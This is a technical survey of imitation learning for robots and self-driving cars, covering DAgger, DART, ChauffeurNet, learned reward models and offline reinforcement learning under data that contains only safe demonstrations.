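Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that drifts too far falls off. A human player supplied the steering. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the player's laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of training with about 1,000 examples each, DAgger's policy never fell off.

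In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because its training data had no examples of what to do that close to one. DAgger collected such examples, and the policy trained on them learned to get free. It travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

A fall in a game harms no one, but on a real road DAgger's early policies would make their mistakes in traffic. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) also point out that people find the labelling tedious and that repeated retraining takes a lot of computation.

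### Disturbing the expert while she demonstrates

DART leaves the expert in control but adds small random disturbances to her actions, which she then has to correct. The training data pair each state with the action she intended. The policy therefore learns to recover without having to drive badly first.

The disturbances should resemble the mistakes that the finished policy will make. DART collects some demonstrations, trains a policy on them and compares the policy's actions with the expert's. It then patterns the next round of disturbances on the policy's errors, scaled to the total error expected after training.

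Laskey and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to walk. During data collection, the disturbances reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, whereas the policies that DAgger ran received 80% less reward than the expert. In a physical test, four people taught a robot to reach an object by pushing clutter aside, and DART performed 62% better on average than behaviour cloning.

The mathematical case for DART assumes that the disturbances don't change how the expert acts, which may not be true of people. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection*, larger disturbances also cover more states but add an error roughly proportional to the square of their size.

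Disturbances can also make demonstrations harder to interpret. Many robot policies now predict several actions at once. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that the later actions in a disturbed demonstration respond to states that the earlier intended actions would not have produced. If the expert's choices depend on what happened before, disturbances in the recent history can also obscure what she was trying to do.

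### Pushing the expert towards obstacles

Random disturbances rarely produce the most dangerous situations. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, choose disturbances that push a robot towards danger. They use model predictive control, which simulates many possible action sequences before choosing what to do:

1. At each moment, a simulator tries 500 or 1,000 control sequences for the next one to four seconds and measures how close each comes to an obstacle.
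2. A program combines the safest sequences to estimate the safest control.
3. It pushes the robot in the opposite direction, with a random strength up to a set limit.
4. The expert responds, and the system records the response she intended.

In simulation, a small quadrotor trained this way flew safely in 73% of runs, compared with 41% for behaviour cloning. In a real room with the same layout, it completed 9 of 12 flights and the cloned policy completed 3, though twelve flights each is a small test. In one recurring failure, the cloned policy backed away from an obstacle correctly but then kept flying backwards, even when the way ahead was clear. Its training data contained little backward flight, so it had few examples of how to start forward again.

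The direction of the push seems to matter. For a four-legged robot, random disturbances did not reduce collisions, DART helped somewhat and targeted disturbances helped most. On a racing track that the policies had not seen before, they covered these average distances before a collision or the end of the lap:

| Training data | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Undisturbed demonstrations | 25.6 m |
| Random disturbances, uniform | 42.9 m |
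| Random disturbances, Gaussian | 49.0 m |
| Disturbances towards danger | 68.2 m |

DAgger did worse than behaviour cloning in the racing experiments on the original track. The expert was a simple program that steered towards the nearest waypoint, and it gave poor steering commands when the car was far from its usual path. An expert that is competent on the normal route may not be competent everywhere the learner ends up.

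Qiu and colleagues used programs as experts and collected their demonstrations in simulation. With the four-legged robot, the pushes reached 70% of the available control, which nobody would accept in a real car with a person at the wheel. The method also needs a simulator and a definition of failure, such as touching an obstacle.

### ChauffeurNet's invented mistakes

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), working at Waymo, took an approach closer to ALVINN's, in which software creates the mistakes. In *ChauffeurNet*, they trained a network on about 60 days of expert driving. Its input is a map seen from above, 80 metres on each side, showing the road, traffic lights and intended route, with other road users as boxes. It outputs the car's path for the next two seconds. Trained by imitation alone, the network could get stuck behind a parked car or hit it.

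Part of the problem was that the network's input included the car's recent path. A car that is already slowing down usually goes on to stop, so a network can predict an expert's stop at a stop sign without using the sign. When the network drives, no expert has already begun to slow the car. Bansal and colleagues hid the past path in half of the training examples to make the network use other cues.

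They then added three things to the training:

- *Altered paths*. Software moves the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turns the car by up to 60 degrees, and fits a smooth curve back to the original start and end. Some of these paths hit other cars or leave the road. Each altered example counts one-tenth as much as a real one.
- *Penalties*. The network loses points if its predicted path overlaps another road user or leaves the road, among other things.
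- *Imitation dropout*. In a random half of the examples, the network gets no credit for copying the path, so only the penalties and a few related prediction tasks guide it.

The collision penalty is simple to calculate:

penalty = average over map cells of (predicted chance that the car is in the cell) × (1 if another road user is there, otherwise 0)

On its own, this penalty would soon stop having any effect. The experts never crashed, so a network that had learned to stay close to their paths would hardly ever incur it. The altered paths keep the penalty useful by continuing to supply collisions.

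The penalty can also reveal masked risk. If the driver braked for a pedestrian, the recording still shows where the pedestrian walked, so a predicted path that continues straight will overlap the pedestrian's position. This works as long as the pedestrian would have walked the same way whatever the car did.

### Which of the additions helped

Bansal and colleagues tested five versions of the network in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. All of them handled simple tasks such as stopping at red lights. The harder situations separated them:

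| Version | Collisions with a parked car | Recovery after drifting off course |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with past path hidden half the time | About half | None |
| With altered paths | About half | About half |
| With altered paths and penalties | About half | About half |
| The same, with imitation counting half as much | About half | All |
| The same, with imitation dropout instead | 10% | All |

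Altered paths were enough to teach the network to recover at lower speeds but not to avoid the parked car, probably because it was trained to imitate altered paths that included collisions while also being penalised for colliding. Switching off imitation in half of the examples let the penalties outweigh it. But this final version did worse than the one with half-weight imitation when approaching a slow car at the highest relative speeds, where it twice tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road.

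The usual test, accuracy on held-out expert driving, would have selected the wrong version. On 10,000 held-out examples, the imitation-only network predicted the experts' paths more accurately than the final version but drove much worse. *ReCogDrive* (2025) describes the same mismatch in a newer planner, which stayed close to the experts' paths on average but still often collided or left the drivable area.

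ChauffeurNet later drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. They expected that handling rare and highly interactive situations, such as merging, would require exploration in simulation, perhaps through reinforcement learning.

### Adding reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets a policy make mistakes in a simulator and learn from them. *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025) describes an earlier system, BC-SAC, that combined reinforcement learning with imitation and trained on 100,000 miles of real driving sorted by difficulty. More recent systems train on camera images or features derived from them.

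In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) rebuilt risky scenes in dense traffic from recordings, using a technique that can render a scene from new viewpoints. The policy first learned by imitating human drivers, then alternated between practice in these scenes and further imitation, which was meant to keep its driving smooth and humanlike. During practice, it lost points for hitting something or straying too far from the expert's position or heading. Its collision rate was about a third that of the imitation methods.

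The follow-up, *RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), splits the policy into a generator that proposes paths and a second network that ranks them by how well they are likely to turn out. The generator first learned from about 50,000 hours of real driving. It then learned from slowed-down versions of its own risky simulated drives, while the ranking network learned by reinforcement learning. The table gives results for 512 difficult safety scenarios and, in the last column, 512 others that tested progress.

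| Training after the initial imitation | Collisions | At-fault collisions | Full progress along the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 26.4% | 51.6% |
| Generator corrected | 28.7% | 10.4% | 39.1% |
| Generator corrected, with more imitation | 40.3% | 19.7% | 52.7% |
| Ranking network only | 33.7% | 16.6% | 72.8% |
| All of these together | 23.4% | 9.2% | 73.6% |

Correcting the generator made it safer but slower. More imitation restored its progress but also brought back almost half of the collisions the correction had removed. The ranking network improved both safety and progress.

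These collision rates are high because Gao and colleagues chose scenarios in which the imitation-trained generator had performed badly. That choice could exaggerate the improvement over that generator. But three other imitation planners, which were not used to select the scenarios, collided in 56% to 59% of them, so the choice probably explains little of the gap.

Some of the gain could come from choosing among several paths. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) separates this effect from that of reinforcement learning in another system, PaIR-Drive, using a composite driving score. Imitation alone scored 88.1, adding a component that reranks the proposed paths raised this to 90.2, and training with imitation and reinforcement learning in parallel raised it to 94.0. In one scene where the vehicle in front braked hard, the human driver braked too, but PaIR-Drive changed lanes.

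Reinforcement learning relies less on the expert and more on the simulator. In RAD, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. A driver who would have braked keeps coming, which can create collisions that would not happen in reality. The recorded road users also don't react badly to a manoeuvre that the careful human driver never tried, so a lane change like PaIR-Drive's could look safer in such a simulator than it would be in real traffic.

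### States with no way back

Recovery data consist of mistakes that someone corrected or could have corrected. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can slow by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If a stationary car blocks the road 20 metres ahead and there is no room to steer round it, the moving car will hit it at about 9 metres per second even with perfect braking.

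An expert can still label this state "brake as hard as possible", and a policy that copied her would reduce the damage. But the policy can't learn from that label that the state was hopeless, or that it should have slowed down 40 metres from the obstacle. In the *uTε* bound, a mistake that leads to such a state can add loss at every remaining step. *u* can then be as large as *T*, which makes the guarantee no better than the original *T*²*ε*.

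Some experiments ran into this limit. In ChauffeurNet's parked-car test, the car sometimes approached too fast to steer round in time, so the 10% collision rate partly reflects the difficulty of the test. Qiu and colleagues found that very strong disturbances push a robot into states that the expert can't recover from, which makes the demonstrations less useful. They also tried a safety filter that takes control when a simulation predicts a collision. It reduced crashes, but often could not save a racing car already heading for the kerb at high speed.

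To avoid these states, a policy needs a measure of how bad they are that influences the actions leading to them. RAD does this by passing the penalty for a simulated crash back to the preceding actions. A value function can do something similar by giving lower values to states closer to danger. Both methods depend on evidence about crashes, which a simulator trained only on safe driving may fail to predict.

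## Robot value and reward models trained only on successes

When every demonstration succeeds, the training data contains no examples of the low values that a value function should give to dangerous states. Roboticists have tried to supply these low values by assuming that unfamiliar states are bad, or by adding failures to the training data, some real and some constructed from recordings of successes.

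### How a value function leads a robot off the path

Luo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid, in which an agent moves from a start square to a goal and loses one point per step. The demonstrations cover only some of the squares, and the expert's value function is undefined on the others. A neural network fitted to the demonstrations still assigns every square a value, and some of these values are too high.

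The agent moves to whichever state has the highest estimated value, so the network's errors don't average out. Suppose ten unfamiliar states are within reach, each with a true value of −30, and the errors are random with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten estimates will be about −22 on average. If the best demonstrated state within reach has a value of −25, the agent will usually leave the path.

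The expert in the grid skips the outer rows only because no shortest route crosses them, whereas the hikers on the headland avoid the cliff edge because they might fall. A network trained on the demonstrations cannot distinguish these two reasons.

An action-value function estimates the total future reward after taking a particular action in a state. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, a function that ignores the action can fit every record perfectly. Such a function assigns the same value to every action in a state, so a robot can't use it to choose the expert's action over any other.

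### Lowering the value of unfamiliar states

Luo and colleagues' correction, *conservative extrapolation*, makes the value fall with distance from the demonstrations. A demonstrated state keeps the expert's value. For any other state *s*,

V(*s*) = V(nearest demonstrated state) − *λ* · (distance to that state)

On the headland, the nearest demonstrated state to the cliff edge is 3 metres away and has a value of −26. If *λ* is 10 per metre, the edge gets −56 instead of the −20 that a straight line would give it. A point 2 metres from the edge gets −36, so a robot that has drifted there will choose to go back.

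The training algorithm, Value Iteration with Negative Sampling (VINS), combines two losses. The first makes the values of successive demonstrated states consistent with the reward between them:

fitting loss = (reward + V′(next state) − V(state))²

V′ is a slowly updated copy of the network, which keeps the target steady during training. For the second loss, the algorithm adds random noise to a demonstrated state *s* to make a "negative sample" *s̃*, and pulls its value towards the conservative one:

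negative-sampling loss = (V′(*s*) − *λ* · distance(*s*, *s̃*) − V(*s̃*))²

Training minimises the first loss plus a constant times the second. The formula uses the *nearest* demonstrated state, but the algorithm uses the state it started from. Luo and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable approximation because demonstrations trace thin paths through a high-dimensional space, so a random nudge almost always moves the state off the path, roughly at a right angle to it.

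To choose actions using its learned values, VINS also trains a dynamics model on the same demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and an action. At each step, it generates random variations on the action that behaviour cloning would choose, predicts the state each would lead to, and takes the action whose predicted state has the highest estimated value.

### Why the penalty applies to states and not to actions

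A robot that has drifted to 2 metres from the edge has to turn inland to get back, which no hiker ever did at that spot. The more common form of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning penalises unfamiliar actions, so it would discourage this turn. Luo and colleagues therefore penalise an action only if it leads to an unfamiliar state.

This requires a dynamics model that can predict the effects of actions the expert did not take in that state. In the experiments, the goal changed between demonstrations, so the expert took different actions from similar positions. If the data instead came from hikers who all walk to the same hut, their actions from similar positions would vary much less, and the dynamics model could ignore the action, just as an action-value function can.

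### What the guarantee assumes

Luo and colleagues prove that a robot using this method stays within a small distance *ε* of the demonstrated states. It also gets close to the goal in at most about twice as many steps as the expert would need. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The cloned policy is nearly right in the demonstrated states.
- The dynamics model is accurate near those states, for actions close to the cloned ones.
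- From any state within *ε* of the demonstrations, some action similar to the expert's reduces the distance to at most a fixed fraction *γ* of *ε*.
- The cloned policy, the values and the true dynamics all change smoothly.

The penalty *λ* also has to be large enough. A correcting action brings a robot at distance *ε* closer by at least (1 − *γ*)*ε*, which adds at least *λ*(1 − *γ*)*ε* to its value. This must outweigh any apparent gain from moving elsewhere. For example, if *ε* is 1 metre and *γ* is 0.5, the correction is worth at least half of *λ*. If another action could appear up to 6 points better, because of real progress or errors in the two models, *λ* must be at least 12.

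The assumption that small deviations can be corrected excludes situations like falling off a cliff, which Luo and colleagues themselves call pathological. The guarantee could still hold on the headland for an *ε* of 1 metre, because a robot 2 metres from the edge can walk back, but it could not cover a robot that might slip 3 metres. The method therefore protects a robot whose errors are small compared with the margin the experts left.

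### Results on a simulated arm

Luo and colleagues tested VINS on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a block and move it to a target (Pick) or push it there (Push). After removing a trained program's failed runs, they used 100 or 200 successful ones as demonstrations. The table shows the share of runs that reached the goal.

| Method | Pick, 100 | Pick, 200 | Push, 100 | Push, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
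| Behaviour cloning | 66.8% | 82.0% | 37.3% | 51.3% |
| VINS | 75.7% | 84.0% | 44.0% | 55.2% |
| VINS without negative sampling | 48.5% | 71.6% | 29.3% | 38.7% |
| VINS without the cloned action as a guide | 28.5% | 43.6% | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| VINS with the true dynamics | 76.3% | 87.0% | 48.7% | 63.8% |

With 100 demonstrations and no negative sampling, using the value function did worse than plain imitation, by 18 percentage points on Pick and 8 on Push. With negative sampling, VINS beat plain imitation by 9 and 7 points, but the advantage shrank to 2 and 4 points with 200 demonstrations. Much of the robot's competence still came from imitation, since success fell steeply when VINS searched all actions instead of those near the cloned one. Luo and colleagues suspect that the dynamics model is unreliable for unusual actions.

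A run failed if the arm did not reach the goal in time, and the penalty for each step was the same everywhere. These experiments therefore show that the method helps a robot recover from drift, but they don't test whether it avoids serious accidents.

### When an unvisited state is not worse

The penalty depends on the assumption that the expert would probably have gone to a nearby state if it were better. This assumption is sound in the grid, where the expert takes the shortest route and each step requires the same effort from her and the agent.

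On the headland, the assumption that leaving the hikers' path is worse could fail for several reasons. The hikers may follow the first trodden path out of habit, although another is just as good. They may go round a stream to keep their boots dry, which a waterproof robot doesn't need to do. Or they may not know about a new footbridge. In each case the robot misses a route that is as good or better, which is arguably acceptable for the sake of caution. The loss may also be temporary, because Luo and colleagues drop negative sampling once the robot can practise and collect bad attempts of its own.

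A more serious weakness is that the penalty measures distance, which is a poor guide to danger. Suppose all the hikers follow a single track 3 metres from the edge, and a tree falls across it. The robot can pass the tree 2.5 metres to the seaward side or 4 metres inland. With *λ* at 10, the penalties are 25 and 40, so the robot takes the seaward route, half a metre from the drop.

The penalty also doesn't correct for masked risk, because it leaves the values of demonstrated states unchanged. If hikers often slip on a wet slab but always catch the handrail, the slab gets the same value as a place where nobody falls. A robot that can't grip the rail would learn that value too.

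Distance is hard to define when the state is a camera image. Adding random noise to a photograph of a safe scene makes it grainy, but it still shows a safe scene. Luo and colleagues suggest adding the noise to a network's internal representation of the image instead, but they did not test this. In their experiments, they chose by hand which parts of the state to disturb, such as the position of the arm or gripper.

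### Playing successes backwards

Many robots now learn from reward models that score a video of an attempt against a written instruction. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot's policy to raise the score. The simplest way to train a reward model is to label each frame of a successful video with the fraction of the task completed so far, from 0 to 1. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, warn that a model trained this way may give high rewards to failures, because its training data contains none.

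They create failures by running part of a successful video backwards. For example, the program might cut a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup after frame 6, then add frames 5, 4 and 3. The result looks as though the robot grasped the cup and dropped it. The target score rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and then falls to 0.3. Training also includes videos paired with unrelated instructions, for which the target score is always zero.

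Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model on failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 simulated tasks that were not in its training data. The rank correlation between its scores and the true order was 0.82, compared with 0.56 for a version trained without rewinding. Policies trained with the full model succeeded about 79% of the time on eight new simulated tasks, roughly twice the rate of the best alternative. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. The robot's reward came from both the learned score and a person who signalled when it had succeeded.

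A test on successful videos alone would have favoured a worse design. ReWiND gives the network the position of only the first frame, because a network given every frame's position can predict progress by counting frames. Giving it all the positions improved the rank correlation between score and time on new successful videos from 0.79 to 0.85, but reduced its ability to rank failures and successes from 0.82 to 0.71.

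Every frame of a rewound video still comes from a success, so rewinding adds new sequences of states but no new states. For example, it can imitate a robot letting go of a cup, but it can't show the cup broken on the floor.

### Changing the instruction

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) keep the video as it is and change the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if the instruction was to do that, a partial success if it was to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it was to clean the pot. Language models propose the new instructions, and another check discards examples whose scores don't fit the video. The researchers also cut successful videos short to represent unfinished attempts. Scores run from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

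The training set contains 45,072 scored examples. Some are real attempts, including natural failures, from RoboArena, a collection that uses only one type of robot. The table shows the average error of a 4-billion-parameter model, in points on the five-point scale.

| Training data | All test examples | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
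| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures alone are too narrow for a general reward model. That seems right, but the comparison probably overstates the benefit of artificial failures. Outside RoboArena, the test examples were made by the same relabelling and shortening as the training data, although people checked them. Training on artificial failures made almost no difference to the results on RoboArena's natural failures.

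Experiments with a physical robot give better evidence that the finished reward model is useful. With rewards from a larger RoboReward model, reinforcement learning raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. With rewards from a person, success reached 75% on the first task and 90% on the second. Each figure comes from 20 trials, and the experiments did not test a reward model trained without artificial failures.

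### Scoring the movement instead of the scene

A reward model can also do without failures if it judges how the robot moves. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, point out that progress is hard to define after a mistake, since a spilled liquid corresponds to no stage of a successful attempt. Their model learns from successful videos to predict how the scene should change over the next short interval. It then compares the predicted change with the actual one, both measured in a network's numerical summary of the images:

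score = direction × size − 0.3 × (1 − size)

*Direction* is 1 if the two changes point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. *Size* is the smaller change divided by the larger. A movement in the right direction but half as large as predicted scores 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. Standing still scores about −0.3, and a movement of the predicted size in the wrong direction scores −1.

This penalises many mistakes as they happen, such as pushing an object the wrong way or too far. But after a serious mistake, the model has to predict what a successful robot would do next in a scene that no successful robot ever faced. That prediction is an extrapolation, as is any estimate of an unvisited state's value.

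### Learning from real failures by comparison

Failed attempts are common in robotics laboratories, but it is hard to judge how much progress each one made. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training a reward model partly on comparisons. Given an instruction and two videos, the model predicts which attempt is better. A successful attempt counts as better than a failed one, so nobody has to score the failure.

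In a controlled experiment, researchers trained versions of the model on 1,709 simulated successes, then added 1,929 failures. They tested how well each version's scores tracked time in successful videos and ranked failed and successful attempts at new tasks. Both measures have a maximum of 1.

| Training | Tracking successful videos | Ranking attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in successful videos | 0.96 | 0.63 |
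| With comparisons, but no real failures | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.98 | 0.92 |

Liang and colleagues also compared the full Robometer with the smaller RoboReward model on a real robot. Practice with Robometer's rewards raised the robot's success rate on one task from 20% to 85%, while with RoboReward's rewards it reached 55%. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object, which reinforced the error.

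### The wrong drawer

Robometer has a similar weakness, despite being trained on failures and mismatched instructions. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used its scores to train a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. Before this training, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and a wrong one in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged.

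The explanation lies in how reinforcement learning uses the scores. When training penalises the policy for straying far from its starting behaviour, the ideal result is

new frequency of an outcome ∝ old frequency × *e*^(score/*β*)

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose *β* is 1 and the scores are 0.8 for the right drawer, 0.75 for the wrong one and 0.2 for every other failure. The formula then raises the right drawer from 17.2% to 25.2% and the wrong drawer from 14.1% to 19.6%. Both grow at the expense of attempts that achieve little, even though the right drawer has the higher score.

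Two common checks miss this problem: the success rate, which rises during training, and Robometer's AUC for separating successes from all failures, which is 0.85. That AUC is high because most failures are attempts that open nothing, which are easy to recognise. Robometer's AUC for telling the right drawer from the wrong one is only 0.54.

The fix is to re-render each attempt with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its starting position. The wrong drawer then appears not to have moved, so opening it gets little reward. The researchers trained policies in simulation with each reward and ran them on a physical robot, with 120 trials per row.

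| Training reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer with re-rendering | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| True task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The repair needs a simulator that can redraw the scene, but no labels. The repair could also hide side effects. If the robot knocked over a vase on its way to the drawer, the new video would show the vase standing.

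### Using crashes to learn values but not actions

A recorded crash shows which states are dangerous, but a robot should not copy the actions that led to it. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore use crashes only to train the networks that estimate value. The policy copies actions from successful runs, giving more weight to those with higher estimated value.

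A trained program drove a simulated robot around a cluttered room to produce 200,000 samples, a tenth of them from runs that ended in a collision. Collisions made up 1.5% of each batch used to train the value networks, to keep the robot from becoming too cautious. The resulting policies then drove the robot in that room and two others.

| Training | Collisions, all rooms | Collisions, hardest room |
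|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on successes | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| Offline reinforcement learning on successes | 12.3% | 27.4% |
| The same, with crashes simply mixed in | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| Crashes used only for values | 10.9% | 25.3% |

The order of the results fits the argument for keeping the two uses apart, but the differences are small. Over the 450 runs the study describes, 10.9% is 49 collisions and 13.1% is 59, a gap that could be due to chance. With this design, the robot can learn from crashes to favour some successful actions over others, but it can't learn an escape that no successful run contained.

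### Failures in simulation

Simulators can supply failures without breaking anything. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator to train a separate risk estimate for each type of failure, such as collisions, excessive force and lost grasps. A real robot then imitates a single video of a person by trying actions close to the person's and choosing those with the lowest predicted risk. If none looks safe, it backs up and tries another way.

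In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) collect the failures of one particular policy. They photograph the robot's workspace and build a realistic digital copy of it in about 20 minutes. In this copy, they move objects by up to 5 centimetres, turn them by up to 30 degrees and disturb the robot's actions. About 500 runs per task produce roughly 200 failures.

The system judges each moment by whether the robot can see the object, whether the object looks familiar and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp it. A network combines these into one score, which is negative when the task is going wrong. The safety value of a state and action is the lowest score from that point to the end of the run, with later scores discounted. Ignoring the discount, a run with scores of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 has a safety value of −0.2 from the start, so the warning comes before the failure. Adding the scores would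 instead give 0.8, which is positive despite the failure.

When a proposed action has a negative value, the system adjusts the action in small steps towards a higher value. This works only if the value slopes upwards towards safe actions, so training makes it fall as an action moves away from a demonstrated one. Luo and colleagues advised against penalising unfamiliar actions in their work on VINS, but here the penalty applies only in states from successful runs and only close to the demonstrated action. The system recovered from 20% of unsafe starting states without shaping of the value function, from 35% with smoothing, and from all of them with smoothing and the slope together.

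On a real robot facing moved and turned objects, the original policy succeeded in 20% to 25% of attempts at two tasks. With the safety system, it succeeded in all 50 attempts at each. A common alternative, which treats disagreement between several copies of a policy as a warning, detected failures barely better than chance. The copies tended to output the same wrong action.

The tests used the same range of disturbances as the simulated training runs. The safety value became unreliable when objects were further out of place than that. The digital copy also modeled contact somewhat too favorably, and predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

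## Offline reinforcement learning on data from safe behaviour

Offline reinforcement learning usually has no added failures like these in its data. Each record lists a state, the action somebody took, the reward and the next state. The aim is to do better than the people in the records, which requires comparing the actions they took with others they could have taken. If those people were careful, the untried actions include the dangerous ones.

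### How one wrong estimate spreads

Most methods learn an action-value function, written Q(*s*, *a*) for action *a* in state *s*. They train it with the Bellman update, which adds the immediate reward to the value of the best action in the next state:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← *r* + *γ* · max Q(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *r* is the reward, *s′* is the next state, and the maximum is over every possible next action *a′*. The discount *γ* is usually just below 1, so that later rewards count slightly less. The example below uses *γ* = 1.

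Suppose one step takes the hikers on the headland from a gate to a fork. Every hiker goes inland at the fork and reaches the hut in 10 more steps. A ledge would get them there in 5, but with a 10% chance of a fall, which carries a penalty of 1,000 points. No hiker has taken the ledge, so the network's estimate of its value has no data behind it.

| Action at the fork | True value | Network's estimate |
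|---|---|---|
| Inland path (every hiker) | −10 | −10 |
| Ledge (no hiker) | about −105 | −4 |

The gate's true value is −1 − 10 = −11. The update uses the higher of the two estimates at the fork, so it gives −1 − 4 = −5. The gate now has the wrong value even though every hiker passed through it, and the next update carries the error back to the state before the gate. A robot that could practise would eventually fall off the ledge and lower the −4 estimate, but a fixed dataset contains nothing that would correct it.

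Picking the highest estimate causes overestimation even if the guesses are right on average, as in the earlier example of ten unfamiliar states. The Bellman update also makes the error accumulate from state to state. Suppose the ledge and the inland path are both worth −10, and the network's guess for the ledge is equally likely to be 6 points too high or 6 points too low. The maximum is −4 half the time and −10 the other half, so it averages −7, which is 3 points too high. If the network also bases its guess for each untried action on its estimate for the recorded one, every earlier state with one such action adds another 3 points, and the estimate ten steps back is about 30 points too high.

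### Early failures on fixed data

In principle, the Bellman update can learn from anybody's data, because it doesn't depend on who chose the actions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed how badly this could fail in practice. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling, and trained new agents on three kinds of data:

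- everything another agent did in a million steps of learning, with a lot of random variation in its actions
- the experience of an agent that was learning at the same time, so that both trained on the same data but only one chose the actions
- a million steps by a trained expert.

In all three cases, the new agents did much worse than the agents that had produced the data. The agent trained on the expert's data soon switched to actions the expert never took, because it extrapolated higher values for them. Its value estimates then grew without limit, and it never learned the task. The data contained enough information to learn the task, since behaviour cloning worked well on it.

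Fujimoto and colleagues named the problem *extrapolation error*. They point out that it can also affect actions that appear a few times in the data, because training gives most weight to common situations. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports similar results on Atari video games, where existing offline algorithms did worse than the single policy that produced their data.

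### Learning from another agent's experience

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, investigated the cause more closely by adapting a 1963 psychology experiment. In that experiment, two young animals had the same visual experience, but only one controlled the movement, and only that one developed adequate vision. In the machine version, an active agent plays a game while a passive agent with the same design trains on the same data in the same order.

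Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn to play well. The active and passive agents' networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed more. After 100 million steps, the two networks gave their highest values to different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

The Bellman update was only part of the explanation. When the passive agent learned from target values computed entirely by the active agent, it stopped overestimating but still played badly in all but the easiest games. In another experiment, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent and kept learning from that agent's play, and its performance collapsed. It also collapsed when the passive agent learned by simple regression on the total rewards that followed each action, a method that involves no maximum.

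Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the error is how the network generalises to actions with few or no records, and that the update amplifies it. This fits the fork example, where a robot at the fork still compares −10 with −4 and takes the ledge even if training leaves the gate's value correct.

The passive agent came closer to the active one when the active agent took more random actions, and fell further behind when it took fewer. This is a problem for learning from experts, because the more consistent they are, the less their records show about the alternatives. Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, and a larger store of data mostly delayed its decline. Training on its own play helped much more. The gap shrank substantially when that play made up 10% to 20% of the training data, and vanished at 50%. For a real car, letting the learner collect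 its own data has the same drawback as DAgger.

### Three forms of pessimism

None of these passive agents had any safeguard against untried actions. Pessimism supplies one, and researchers have built it in several ways.

One approach is to stay near the recorded policy. In BCQ, proposed by Fujimoto and colleagues, a generative model learns to generate actions like those in the records, a second network can adjust each action slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest value. The method is equivalent to behaviour cloning if the model generates a single action with no adjustment, and to ordinary Q-learning if the number of actions and the size of the adjustments are unlimited. At the fork, the model would generate only the inland path, so the agent would never consider the ledge's −4. BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the policy that produced the data on every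 task, although behaviour cloning was best on pure expert data.

Another approach lowers the values themselves. In *Dealing with the Unknown*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2021) describe the best-known version, conservative Q-learning (CQL), which adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = *α* · (average Q of the actions the new policy prefers − average Q of the recorded actions)

If the policy prefers the ledge, the penalty is *α* · (−4 + 10) = 6*α*. Training can reduce it by lowering the ledge's value or raising the inland path's. Once the policy prefers the inland path, the two averages are equal and the penalty is zero.

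The remaining approach penalises uncertainty. The algorithm trains several copies of the value function separately and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from their average. Suppose five copies value the ledge at 0, −2, −4, −6 and −8. The average is −4 and the standard deviation is about 2.8. Subtracting three standard deviations gives −12.5, so the robot goes inland. Subtracting two gives −9.7, which is still better than the inland route's −10, so the robot takes the ledge. Li, Tang and colleagues warn that these methods are very sensitive to the size of the multiple and to the quality of the uncertainty estimate. If all the copies make the same wrong guess, their disagreement is zero and the algorithm applies no penalty.

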